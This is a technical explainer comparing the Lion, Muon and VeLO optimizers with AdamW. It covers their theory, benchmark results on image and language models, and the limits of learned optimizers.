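In *signSGD* (2018), Bernstein, Wang and colleagues studied updates that use only the sign of each gradient, mainly to reduce communication between machines that train one model together. Each machine sends one bit per weight, up or down, and a central server sends back the majority vote, also one bit per weight. With ordinary 32-bit gradients, each machine would send 32 times as much.

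Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, which can push a weight the wrong way. Suppose that, for some weight, four batches of data in five give a gradient of −1 and the fifth gives +6. The average is +0.4, so the weight should go down, but signSGD raises it in four steps out of five. Signum, a variant in the same paper, reduces this problem by taking the sign of a running average of gradients, $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$.

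Lion differs from Signum only in having two rates instead of one. With $\beta=0.9$ in Signum, the newest gradient counts for 10% of the average, and most of the rest comes from the previous ten or so steps. With $\beta=0.99$, Signum averages over about 100 steps, but the newest gradient counts for only 1%. Lion gives the newest gradient 10% and spreads the other 90% over about 100 steps. In the example, Lion's stored average settles near 0.4, and a new gradient of −1 gives a blend of about $0.36-0.1=0.26$, which is still positive, so the weight usually moves the right way.

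Chen, Liang and colleagues tested whether the second rate matters. They trained an image classifier with 22 million weights using the sign of a single average. It reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet whether the rate was 0.9 or 0.99, compared with 79.5% for Lion and 78.9% for AdamW. Lion also beat the single-average versions on a larger classifier and a set of language models. The sign alone was therefore not enough to beat AdamW in these tests.

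Every ingredient of Lion has a human-designed precedent. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a combination of existing parts. The sign comes from signSGD, the running average from classical momentum, the extra weight on the newest gradient from Nesterov momentum, and the separate decay term from AdamW. Adam is also closely related to signSGD. Liu points out that if Adam's two averages have no memory, its update is $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, the sign of the gradient.

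### What equal steps change

Lion's updates are larger than Adam's at the same learning rate, because Lion moves a weight by the full $\eta$ even when its gradient keeps changing sign. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore used learning rates usually 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's. Weight decay acts through the product $\eta\lambda$, so they raised $\lambda$ to compensate. For one image classifier, they used $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$ with AdamW, and $\eta=0.0001$ and $\lambda=10$ with Lion.

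Equal steps also keep a weight from settling near its best value, so it jumps back and forth by $\eta$ until the schedule lowers the learning rate. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest that the noise from these jumps acts as regularization, meaning it discourages the network from fitting its training examples too closely. They trained an image classifier of 87 million weights with each optimizer and then added random noise to the finished weights. The training loss rose from 0.61 to 3.74 with AdamW, and from 0.75 to 1.37 with Lion. Lion's network also classified new images more accurately. The noise test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same noise disturbs a network with large weights less, and the two optimizers may leave weights of different sizes.

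Lion's equal steps also move the weights in directions that gradient descent does not. Consider a tiny network whose output depends only on the product of two weights, $w_1w_2$. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so the gradients always satisfy $g_1w_1-g_2w_2=0$. With $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0.25$, the gradients are in the ratio 0.25 to 2, and $0.25\times2-2\times0.25=0$. If both gradients are positive, Lion replaces them with 1, and the expression becomes $2-0.25=1.75$. Lion therefore moves the weights between networks that compute the same thing, as well as towards better ones.

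Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, measured this drift on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Lion drifted more than gradient descent or Adam, as did optimizers that are themselves neural networks. When they mixed Lion's update with that of gradient descent, a larger share of Lion brought more drift and a lower training loss. The link between drift and loss is only a correlation, since a larger share of Lion also changes many other things.

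Lion needs less memory than AdamW. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, AdamW's averages take up 60 GB across the chips when stored as 32-bit numbers, and Lion's take up 30 GB. Lion also does less arithmetic, which makes each step faster. Chen, Liang and colleagues measured 2% to 15% more steps per second than with AdamW or Adafactor, an optimizer designed to save memory.

### The theory of bounded weights

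Lion had no theory behind it when it appeared. Chen, Liu and colleagues later found that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ minimizes the loss subject to every weight staying between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

The bound holds because the sign term can move a weight by at most $\eta$ per step, while the decay term grows with the weight. Suppose $\lambda=10$ and a weight has reached 0.1. The decay term pulls it back by $\eta\times10\times0.1=\eta$, which is the most the sign term can push it outwards. Beyond 0.1, the decay term is larger, so a weight that starts outside the bound moves towards it, and its distance from the bound shrinks to at most $1-\eta\lambda$ times its previous value at each step. Adam's update has no such fixed maximum, so this argument doesn't directly apply to AdamW.

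Rearranging the update gives another view of it:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\text{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The allowed weights form a box, and the expression in the large brackets is one of its corners. Each step moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards the corner determined by the gradients. Mathematicians call this a Frank–Wolfe step. *LionMuon* (2026), which alternates Lion's updates with Muon's, describes both as Frank–Wolfe steps.

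If the best weights lie inside the box, Lion's weight decay doesn't change where training ends up, at least in theory. Even a tiny gradient produces a full step in Lion, which is enough to hold a weight in place against the decay. In plain gradient descent, decay pulls every weight towards zero and so shifts the final answer.

To prove that Lion reaches such a point, Chen, Liu and colleagues needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as the process runs, like the energy of a ball rolling with friction. The loss itself won't do, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while. With $m$ as the running average of gradients, and for weights inside the box, their function is

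$$H=f(w)+k\sum_i\left(|m_i|+\lambda w_i m_i\right)$$

where $f$ is the loss and $k$ is a positive constant. Each term in the sum is zero or positive, because $|\lambda w_i|\le1$. It is zero if the average gradient is zero or if the weight is already at the wall towards which the gradient pushes it. The proof that $H$ always falls applies to infinitely small steps and exact gradients. With real steps, $H$ falls as long as the steps are small enough.

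Their experiments fit the theory. In an image network trained with $\lambda=10$, all the weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps, while without decay they kept growing. In another test, stronger decay sped up training, but the final loss began to rise once $\lambda$ passed about 0.56, presumably because the box was too small to contain the best weights.

Later work treats the bound as a general effect of combining decay with updates of limited size. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the proof to Muon, where the bound limits how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay to a weight only when the optimizer is also pushing that weight towards zero. Decay then never opposes a push away from zero, and the corresponding Lyapunov function doesn't include the bound.

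None of this explains why Lion should beat AdamW. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that the gradients shrink at least as fast as $K^{-1/4}$ over $K$ steps, so halving them can take 16 times as many steps. Gradient descent has the same guarantee. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves this rate with fewer assumptions and notes that no method can guarantee a faster one under standard conditions. Both proofs require weight decay weak enough that $\eta\lambda$ is at most $1/(2K)$. The 2024 paper reports that, with decay this weak, weights that start in the inner half of the box never get more than three quarters of the way to its walls.

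Some real runs meet that condition. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained their 7.5-billion-weight language model with $\eta=0.0001$ and $\lambda=0.01$, which gives a bound of ±100. The run lasted about 100,000 steps, which could move a weight by about 10 at most, so the bound had no effect. Wen and colleagues found that a decay of about 0.6 worked best for Lion on smaller language models, and that value would give a bound of about ±1.7. For the image classifier with $\lambda=10$, the bound was ±0.1. The decay acts over about 1,000 steps, and the run lasted about 90,000, so the bound probably took effect early.

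## Does Lion produce better models or the same models sooner?

Lion mostly produces the same models sooner, and for language models it often doesn't do even that. In Google's own tests, Lion reduced the compute needed to train several image models and made some of them more accurate than AdamW did. On Google's largest language models, it only matched the older optimizer's loss. Outside teams that tuned both optimizers on language models have mostly found that Lion does about as well as AdamW or slightly worse. Only the image results could be a capability gain, and the published tests don't settle whether AdamW would catch up with more compute.

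### The savings Google measured

Chen, Liang and colleagues reported these savings:

| Training task | Older optimizer | Saving with Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers pre-trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images | AdamW | 3 to 5 times less compute |
| Diffusion model that generates 256×256 images | AdamW | 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Language model with 336 million weights, Wikipedia text | AdamW | 1.6 times faster |
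| Language model with 336 million weights, old books | AdamW | 1.5 times faster |
| Language model with 731 million weights, old books | AdamW | 2 times faster |
| Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, 300 billion tokens of text | Adafactor | None |

The JFT figure compares two different networks. Both are Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into small squares and process them much as a language model processes pieces of text. A ViT-L with 305 million weights, trained with Lion, was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ViT-H with 633 million weights, trained with AdamW, and took a third of the pre-training compute. On ReaL, a set of corrected labels for the ImageNet test images, it took a fifth. Lion saved this compute by allowing the use of a network half the size, not by training the same network five times faster. The smaller network also takes less compute to run after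 training.

In the diffusion experiments, Lion needed fewer steps than AdamW. It reached AdamW's final quality after 440,000 steps, so the AdamW run must have lasted about a million. Lion finished with an FID of 4.1 against AdamW's 4.7 (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better). The team kept the learning rate constant in these runs, so the two optimizers can be fairly compared at any step. Lion did not clearly improve a model that generates images from text, but it did help a second model that enlarges those images.

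The speedups on small language datasets need more caution. They seem to have been measured from learning curves, and the learning rate was falling during these runs. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip while the learning rate is falling, and recommend comparing only finished models.

Lion's smaller memory use can also reduce the hardware needed for training. Training a ViT-B/16 (87 million weights, with images split into 16-pixel squares) on batches of 4,096 images required at least 16 TPU v4 chips with AdamW but only 8 with Lion. Using 8 chips doesn't halve the chip-hours, because each step takes longer than it would on 16, so the benefit goes to developers who don't have 16 chips.

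### Higher accuracy on images

To compare model quality, Chen, Liang and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, giving each optimizer the same number of passes over the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. "Augmentation" means the team randomly distorted the training images and blended pairs of them, a standard way to avoid fitting the training set too closely.

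| Network | Augmentation | AdamW | Lion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.34 | 76.45 | 0.11 |
| Mixer-B/16 | No | 68.12 | 70.11 | 1.99 |
| ViT-S/16 | No | 76.12 | 76.70 | 0.58 |
| ViT-S/16 | Yes | 78.89 | 79.46 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 75.48 | 77.44 | 1.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 80.12 | 80.77 | 0.65 |
| CoAtNet-3 | Yes | 84.45 | 84.87 | 0.42 |

The choice of optimizer hardly mattered for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which is an older design that is easier to train. Lion's largest gains were on big networks trained without augmentation.

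If Lion works partly as regularization, as its higher training error and better accuracy on new images suggest, it should help less when something else is already preventing overfitting. Augmentation did cut the ViT-B/16 gain by two thirds, but the smaller ViT-S/16 kept all of its gain, so regularization can't be the whole explanation. AdamW with augmentation reached 80.12%, well above the 77.44% that Lion reached without it. Anyone who uses AdamW can turn on augmentation, so AdamW can also achieve most of the two-point gain.

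The ViT runs in the table used 4,096 images per batch, which also favoured Lion. When Chen, Liang and colleagues varied the batch size for ViT-B/16 with augmentation, Lion did best at 4,096 and AdamW at 256. AdamW's 80.12% is therefore not its best result, and the gap should be smaller than 0.65 points with each optimizer at its own best batch size.

Small batches make training slower, however. At 256 images per batch, the same 300 passes over ImageNet take 16 times as many steps as at 4,096, and a developer can't spread a small batch efficiently over many chips. Lion's advantage grew with batch size. With 32,000 images per batch and only about 11,000 steps, it reached 77.9% against AdamW's 75.4%. A developer with many chips and little time would get a better model from Lion, but one with more time could use AdamW with small batches instead.

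### Would AdamW catch up?

The closest thing to a test of whether AdamW can match Lion given more training steps is a comparison on ViT-L. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained this network with Lion for 1 million steps, and it was more accurate than a ViT-L that another Google team had earlier trained with AdamW for 4 million. Different teams trained the two networks, so other settings may also have differed.

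But a developer can also spend a larger budget on a larger network. These are the ImageNet accuracies, in percent, after pre-training on JFT and further training on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights | Older optimizer | Lion | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 305 million | 87.72 (AdamW) | 88.50 | 6% |
| ViT-H | 633 million | 88.55 (AdamW) | 89.09 | 5% |
| ViT-g | 1.04 billion | 90.25 (Adafactor) | 90.52 | 3% |
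| ViT-G | 1.88 billion | 90.45 (Adafactor) | 90.71 | 3% |

AdamW with ViT-H slightly outperforms Lion with the smaller ViT-L, 88.55% to 88.50%. Adafactor with ViT-G reaches 90.45%, just below the 90.52% that Lion reaches with the smaller ViT-g. In the scale test, Lion's advantage shrinks as the networks grow, both in percentage points and as a share of the remaining errors. This test doesn't isolate the effect of network size, because the two larger networks also had ten times as many training images. On ImageNet alone, by contrast, Lion's gains were larger for larger ViTs.

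Lion's biggest quality gain on a large model was on BASIC-L, which learns from 6.6 billion pairs of images and captions. Replacing Adafactor with Lion in both stages of training raised its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, measured without training on ImageNet's labels, from 85.7% to 88.3%. That removed 18% of the errors and beat the previous best result from any model by two points. After further training on ImageNet itself, the gap narrowed to 0.2 points, with 91.1% for Lion and 90.9% for Adafactor. Lion produced a better model for the same budget, but nobody reported whether Adafactor would catch up with a longer run or a bigger network.

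Lion can be read either as a new learning rule whose effect is efficiency or as one that brings a real but narrow quality gain in vision. The evidence favours the efficiency reading if "capability gain" has its strict meaning, because augmentation, smaller batches and larger networks each recover part or all of what Lion adds. The quality reading fits the experience of a developer who has fixed the network, the images and the batch size. In nearly every vision test of that kind, Lion's model was more accurate, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. A decisive experiment would be to train ViT-B/16 with augmentation, using AdamW at the batch size that suits it best, for two, four and eight times as long, and see whether its accuracy levels off below Lion's. This would take little compute by today's standards.

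These vision figures come from the team that discovered Lion, but the team tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimizer. It also compared Lion on two ViTs with four human-designed relatives of Adam and with PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an earlier automated search. Lion came first on both ViTs. PowerSign and AddSign came last, more than a point behind AdamW, so the earlier search had not improved on AdamW.

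### Language models and the effect of more data

On 300 billion tokens, Chen, Liang and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor at any point in training. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the next token as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 candidates. The models trained with Lion nevertheless scored slightly higher on tasks that they saw one worked example of:

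| Weights | 3 text-writing tasks: Adafactor | Lion | 21 comprehension tasks: Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 11.1 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 2.1 billion | 15.6 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 7.5 billion | 24.1 | 24.7 | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The gain on the writing tasks falls from 1.0 to 0.6 points as the models grow, and on the comprehension tasks from 0.7 to 0.4. The team calls perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. It suggests the difference vanished because massive, high-quality datasets leave less room for optimizers to differ. That would fit with Lion working as regularization. The 7.5-billion-weight model trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 1.6 trillion, so there was little risk of it memorising its training text. On the Wikipedia dataset, by contrast, the largest model overfitted so badly that the team left it out.

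Lion did slightly better than AdamW when the team further trained T5 language models on a set of standard language tests. The largest model, with 11 billion weights, averaged 91.60 with Lion and 91.08 with AdamW. But the team reported each run's highest scores on the same data it used to choose them, which makes any optimizer look a little better than it is.

### Comparisons by outside teams

Lion's inventors found it better than Adafactor on language models, while the inventors of Sophia, a newer optimizer, found Lion slightly worse than AdamW. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such results may conflict because people who invent an optimizer usually know how to tune it better than its rivals. Schlotthauer and colleagues, who work at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute and invented none of the three optimizers they tested, compared AdamW,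 Lion and Sophia on language models with 2.7 billion weights, trained on 60 billion tokens of text.

The team first tried 365 combinations of settings for each optimizer on a small model with 50 million weights, then used the best on the large one. Lion's run took the fewest GPU-hours, and its loss fell fastest at the start, but it later fell behind. When all 60 billion tokens were new, AdamW ended with the lowest loss on both training text and unseen text, and it did clearly best on four standard sets of questions. Lion did relatively better when the team trained a different network design on the same 12 billion tokens five times.

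The team ran each combination only once, so small differences could be chance. It tuned the learning rate but not the weight decay, which it set to the recommended 1.0 for Lion. Wen and colleagues found 0.6 best, so Lion may have been at a slight disadvantage. Schlotthauer and colleagues also cite two earlier independent comparisons, on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. In both, the optimizers performed about equally well, except that AdamW did better on a few tasks.

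At EPFL in Switzerland, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with about a dozen optimizers, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. Their results for Lion depend on batch size, as Google's did:

- With 16,000 tokens per batch and a model of 124 million weights, Lion did poorly, probably because small batches make the signs of the gradients less reliable.
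- With 262,000 tokens per batch, Lion at least matched AdamW on the same model.
- With a million tokens per batch and a model of 720 million weights, the advantage was gone, and Semenov and colleagues conclude that Lion scales poorly.
- On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, AdamW was far ahead of Lion after 44 billion tokens. The team did not tune the settings again for this model.

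Lion overtook AdamW on the 124-million-weight model with a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over 6% or 25% of the run instead of 1.6%. On shorter runs, Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 also beat AdamW with the usual 0.1, but AdamW improved in the same way when its weight decay was raised to 0.5.

Chen, Liang and colleagues described Lion as less sensitive than AdamW to its settings, based on tests with a ViT. On language models, Lion seems to be more sensitive. In the EPFL tests, Lion's training broke down at a learning rate of 0.002, at which several other optimizers did best. Its learning rate also had to be halved when the model grew from 124 to 210 million weights, unlike AdamW's. Schlotthauer and colleagues also found that Lion's settings carried over from small models to large ones only if the learning rate was very close to the best value.

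The most careful tuning was by Wen and colleagues. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept the change if the loss improved by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

$$\hat L(D)=\alpha D^{-B}+\beta,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\hat L$ the final loss. A rival's speedup is how many times more tokens AdamW would need, according to this curve, to match the rival's loss.

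On models with 130 to 520 million weights, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW by this measure and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Faster steps could make up for this. If Lion needs 5% more tokens and its steps run 2% to 15% faster, the whole run takes between 3% more time and 9% less. So compared with a tuned baseline, Lion's main benefit for language models is that it uses less memory.

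### Which models used Lion

BASIC-L is the best documented large model trained with Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues report that Google also uses Lion in production to train the model that predicts whether people will click on its search ads, but they give no figure for the gain. MosaicML also used Lion to train MPT-7B, a language model it released openly in 2023, according to the model card.

Lion has not displaced AdamW in language modelling. In 2025, Wen and colleagues observed that developers had hardly adopted any of the newer optimizers for their main training runs. The notable exception they named was Kimi K2, a very large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon.

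### Muon, a rule that people designed

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Like Lion, it stores one running average of the gradients per weight and discards much of the information about their size. Lion does this for each number separately. Muon does it for a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix $M$ of averaged gradients can be written as

$$M=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the factors by which $M$ stretches a vector along each of its main directions. Muon sets all of these factors to 1 and moves the weights along $-UV^\top$.

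A small example shows the difference. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by 3 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 1. Lion would replace every entry with its sign, which gives a matrix of ones. That matrix stretches $(1,1)$ by 2 and $(1,-1)$ by 0, so the weaker direction drops out of the update altogether. For Muon, $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix, which treats both directions equally.

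Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result using only matrix multiplications. The simplest version scales $M$ down until no factor exceeds 1 and then repeats

$$X\leftarrow\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^\top X.$$

Each round turns a factor $s$ into $1.5s-0.5s^3$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon usually runs five rounds of a more elaborate formula of this type.

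Muon did better than Lion in both large comparisons on language models. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon consistently beat tuned AdamW, while Lion was about level with it. Semenov and colleagues found that a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all weights was reliable at every model size and batch size they tried. Two refinements of Adam, AdEMAMix and MARS, were better still on their 720-million-weight models. Wen and colleagues, who ranked Muon above MARS, attributed the disagreement mainly to the smaller batches in most of Semenov and colleagues' runs.

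Muon's gain had shrunk to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, and its extra matrix multiplications can make each step up to 10% slower, which would cancel that gain. On ten standard tests, the finished models averaged 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon. From 16 runs, Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights if the training text grew in proportion to the model.

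Later experiments at NVIDIA suggest otherwise. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, on as many as 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, consistently beat AdamW, most clearly with very large batches. AdamW got worse beyond a certain batch size, while Muon and SOAP trained as well per token with batches of up to 100 million tokens as with smaller ones. At that size, 3 trillion tokens take only 30,000 steps, and a developer can use far more chips at once.

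Batch size may explain much of the conflict, because Wen and colleagues chose the best batch size for each optimizer. The NVIDIA team also did not tune every optimizer separately, but set the learning rates so that each one changed the weights by about the same amount per step. This is fairer than using the same learning rate for all of them, but the best amount of change may differ between optimizers, so AdamW could have done better with separate tuning. The team didn't test Lion.

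*Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) runs a version of the catch-up test on Muon, using diffusion models that generate the paths of physical systems. After the same number of steps, Muon and SOAP had a loss 18% lower than AdamW's. Each pass over the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP as with AdamW, which removed much of the advantage. Even when AdamW was given more passes to make up for this, Muon and SOAP reached a lower loss in the same time or less. Loss does not directly measure the quality of the generated paths, but this test gave AdamW extra training, which Google's diffusion test of Lion did not.

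The measured differences between Lion and Muon are as follows.

| | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Program search, then simplified by people | Designed by people |
| Running averages per weight | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens needed, compared with tuned AdamW, up to 520 million weights | About the same, at worst 5% slower | Up to 1.4 times fewer |
| Tokens needed at 1.2 billion weights | Not tested | About 1.1 times fewer |
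| Time per step, compared with AdamW | Slightly less | Up to 10% more for language models, 45% more in the diffusion test |
| Large models trained with it | BASIC-L, MPT-7B | Kimi K2 |

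## Did learned optimizers such as VeLO beat hand-designed ones?

VeLO beat Adam by wide margins on small networks similar to those it was trained on, but lost that lead on large ones. In an independent 2023 test, it did not reliably beat ordinary optimizers left at their default settings. The learned optimizers of 2026 take only a few GPU-hours to train and beat AdamW on language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But Muon still beat the newest of them at that size in the only comparison that included both.

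Lion and Muon are formulas that fit on a few lines. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, which engineers train by having it train other networks and measuring how well those networks perform.

### From an LSTM in 2016 to VeLO

As early as 1992, researchers had machines learn simple update rules for simple networks. Modern work on learned optimizers began in 2016, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, as the optimizer. It handled each weight separately, and they trained it by backpropagating through short sequences of its updates. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that it reached a lower loss than gradient descent or Adam on small problems.

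The difficulty with this design is cost. A model with 100 million weights needs 100 million updates per step, so whatever network computes them has to be tiny, and a tiny network can't behave differently on many kinds of task. VeLO gets around this by splitting the work. A model's weights come in tables called tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and a large model has far fewer tensors than weights. At each training step:

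1. An LSTM with 512 units runs once per tensor. It reads a summary of how training is going and outputs a step-size factor and a set of mixing proportions.
2. VeLO uses the proportions to blend a bank of ready-made tiny networks into one tiny network for that tensor.
3. The tiny network, which has two layers of four units, runs once for every weight in the tensor and computes its update.

The computationally heavy part therefore runs only once per tensor. The LSTMs also share a signal, so the update to one layer can depend on what is happening in the other layers.

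The tiny network's inputs resemble Adam's memory. They include running averages of the gradient at three speeds ($\beta=0.9$, 0.99 and 0.999) and one average of the squared gradient, so VeLO stores at least four numbers per weight where Adam stores two and Lion one. The LSTM also reads the training loss, as a set of signals near −1 when the loss is falling and near +1 when it is diverging. And it reads how much of the run is over, through nine features of the form

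$$\tanh\left(10\left(\tfrac{t}{T}-s\right)\right)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total and $s$ a fixed fraction such as 0.9. With $s=0.9$, the feature stays near −1 for most of the run, reaches 0 at 90% and ends at 0.76. It works as a soft switch for the final phase.

VeLO has no preset learning-rate schedule, but Metz and colleagues found that its steps grow quickly at the start of training and shrink gradually later, and that the loss drops sharply just before the end. Its step sizes also differ between tensors of the same model by up to six orders of magnitude, a range that no hand-designed optimizer in their tests produced.

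### How to train an optimizer

Metz and colleagues randomly generated the many training problems that meta-training needs, choosing a network type, dataset, loss and layer sizes for each. They varied the problems further by, for example, changing the numerical precision or delaying some gradients. VeLO trained a new model from start to finish on each problem, and the model's final training loss was VeLO's score.

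To improve VeLO, they needed to know how that score would change if they altered VeLO's own weights, $\theta$. Backpropagating through thousands of training steps gives wildly unstable answers, because a minute change in the optimizer early on can send the whole run somewhere else. They used evolution strategies instead, which need only the final scores. The method draws a random change $\epsilon$, trains one model with $\theta+\epsilon$ and another with $\theta-\epsilon$, and compares the final losses $L$. Over $P$ such pairs, the estimated gradient is

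$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\left[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the changes. Suppose VeLO had a single weight, $\theta=3$, and the final loss were $\theta^2$, whose true slope at 3 is 6. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the two runs give 9.61 and 8.41, and the estimate is $0.1\times1.2/0.02=6$. With other random draws the estimate would be higher or lower, but the average is still 6. Strictly, the method finds the slope of a smoothed version of $L$, and the smoothing is what makes it stable.

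The drawback is that two complete training runs yield only one noisy estimate of how to improve VeLO. Each update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. Metz and colleagues reduced the compute needed by sampling quick tasks more often and by starting with short runs on small problems. Meta-training still used between 1,000 and 4,000 TPU-based accelerators for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. If VeLO halved the compute needed for every training run, developers would have to use it on runs that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months to save as much compute as meta-training used.

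The sampled problems included training other learned optimizers. Metz and some of the same colleagues had already used a learned optimizer to train itself in 2020. An optimizer that could train a better successor might start a chain of improvements, but the field has not come to rely on this approach. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to adjust the weights of their learned optimizers.

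### The goal was training loss

Metz and colleagues trained VeLO to minimize a model's training loss at the end of a run, which measures how well the model fits examples it has already seen. A capability gain means doing better on unseen examples, and an optimizer can lower training loss by overfitting without achieving this. The researchers could have scored VeLO on held-out data instead, as some earlier work on learned optimizers did, and they list better control over the two goals as an open problem.

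A lower training loss with VeLO is, by itself, evidence that it fits the training data more efficiently, not that the trained model does better on unseen data. This distinction matters less when the dataset is so large that the model sees each example only once, as in much language-model training, because the training loss then measures performance on unseen data. It matters a lot for image classifiers, which train on the same photographs many times.

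Because VeLO is trained to minimize the final loss, its learning curves are also hard to interpret. The loss can stall or even rise for part of a run and still end low, so comparing VeLO with another optimizer halfway through training would be an unfair test.

### Results on small tasks

The main result comes from VeLOdrome, a set of 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. For every task, Metz and colleagues trained a model with VeLO for 10,000 steps, then worked out how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to reach the same loss. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times as many on about half of them and more than 16 times as many on 14%.

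However, only Adam's learning rate was tuned, and its other settings or a schedule for lowering the rate could also have mattered. NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum) was a tougher opponent. The VeLO paper tried 1,000 combinations of its settings on each task, including a schedule, and VeLO still did better on more than 85% of the tasks in a single run. The paper doesn't report this lead as a speedup, but it is evidently smaller than the 4- and 16-fold speedups over Adam.

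The comparison counts steps, and VeLO's steps can take longer. In timings by Rezk and colleagues, a VeLO step took 39% longer than a NAdamW step on an ad-click prediction model, and 18% longer than a step with ordinary momentum on an image classifier. Step times were almost the same on two other models. Even with steps that took 39% longer, VeLO would train about 2.9 times as fast if it needed a quarter as many steps.

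On larger problems, VeLO usually did about as well as good baselines. It matched or beat Adam, tuned with 20 trials, on five of six workloads from an early version of AlgoPerf, the optimizer benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. It also matched a hand-tuned Adam on a 200-million-weight Transformer that plays 46 Atari games. Its best result outside VeLOdrome was on a network that predicts the energies of crystals, where 46,000 steps with VeLO did better than 184,000 steps with the usual method.

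### The failures Metz and colleagues reported

VeLO's inventors were open about where it broke down, and nearly all the failures lie beyond the sizes and kinds of problem in its meta-training:

- *Large models.* On vision Transformers, VeLO kept up with an Adam baseline that Google's researchers had refined for over a year, as long as the models were of the smaller ViT-B type. It fell behind on models with 300 million and 650 million weights. These runs used each image less than once, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap.
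- *Language models.* With 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the numbers inside the network grew without limit. A little weight decay fixed this, and VeLO then beat Adafactor with small batches but lost with very large ones. With 8 billion weights, it was unstable even with weight decay and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, which had a quarter of the batch size.
- *Long runs.* VeLO's meta-training went up to 200,000 steps. Its lead shrank near that length, and on the crystal network a run of 200,000 steps or more gave a worse model than a shorter one.
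- *Continued training.* Developers often train a finished model further, but VeLO had only ever started from random weights. When it restarted on a partly trained model, the loss shot up and recovered only in part.
- *Reinforcement learning.* VeLO learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, but much less well than Adam did. With a different training method, the robot only learned to stand still.

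VeLO's limit on run length and its trouble with restarts have the same cause. VeLO is a network fitted to examples of training, and like other networks it does worst on cases unlike its examples. Adam's formula wasn't fitted to examples, so it doesn't have this problem. It also doesn't use information about how much of the run is complete, which somewhat hurts its performance on short tasks but means its behavior doesn't change after step 200,000.

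### An independent test

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four AlgoPerf workloads: a recommendation model on advertising data (Criteo), a network that reconstructs MRI scans (FastMRI), a ResNet-50 image classifier (ImageNet) and a graph network that predicts properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings.

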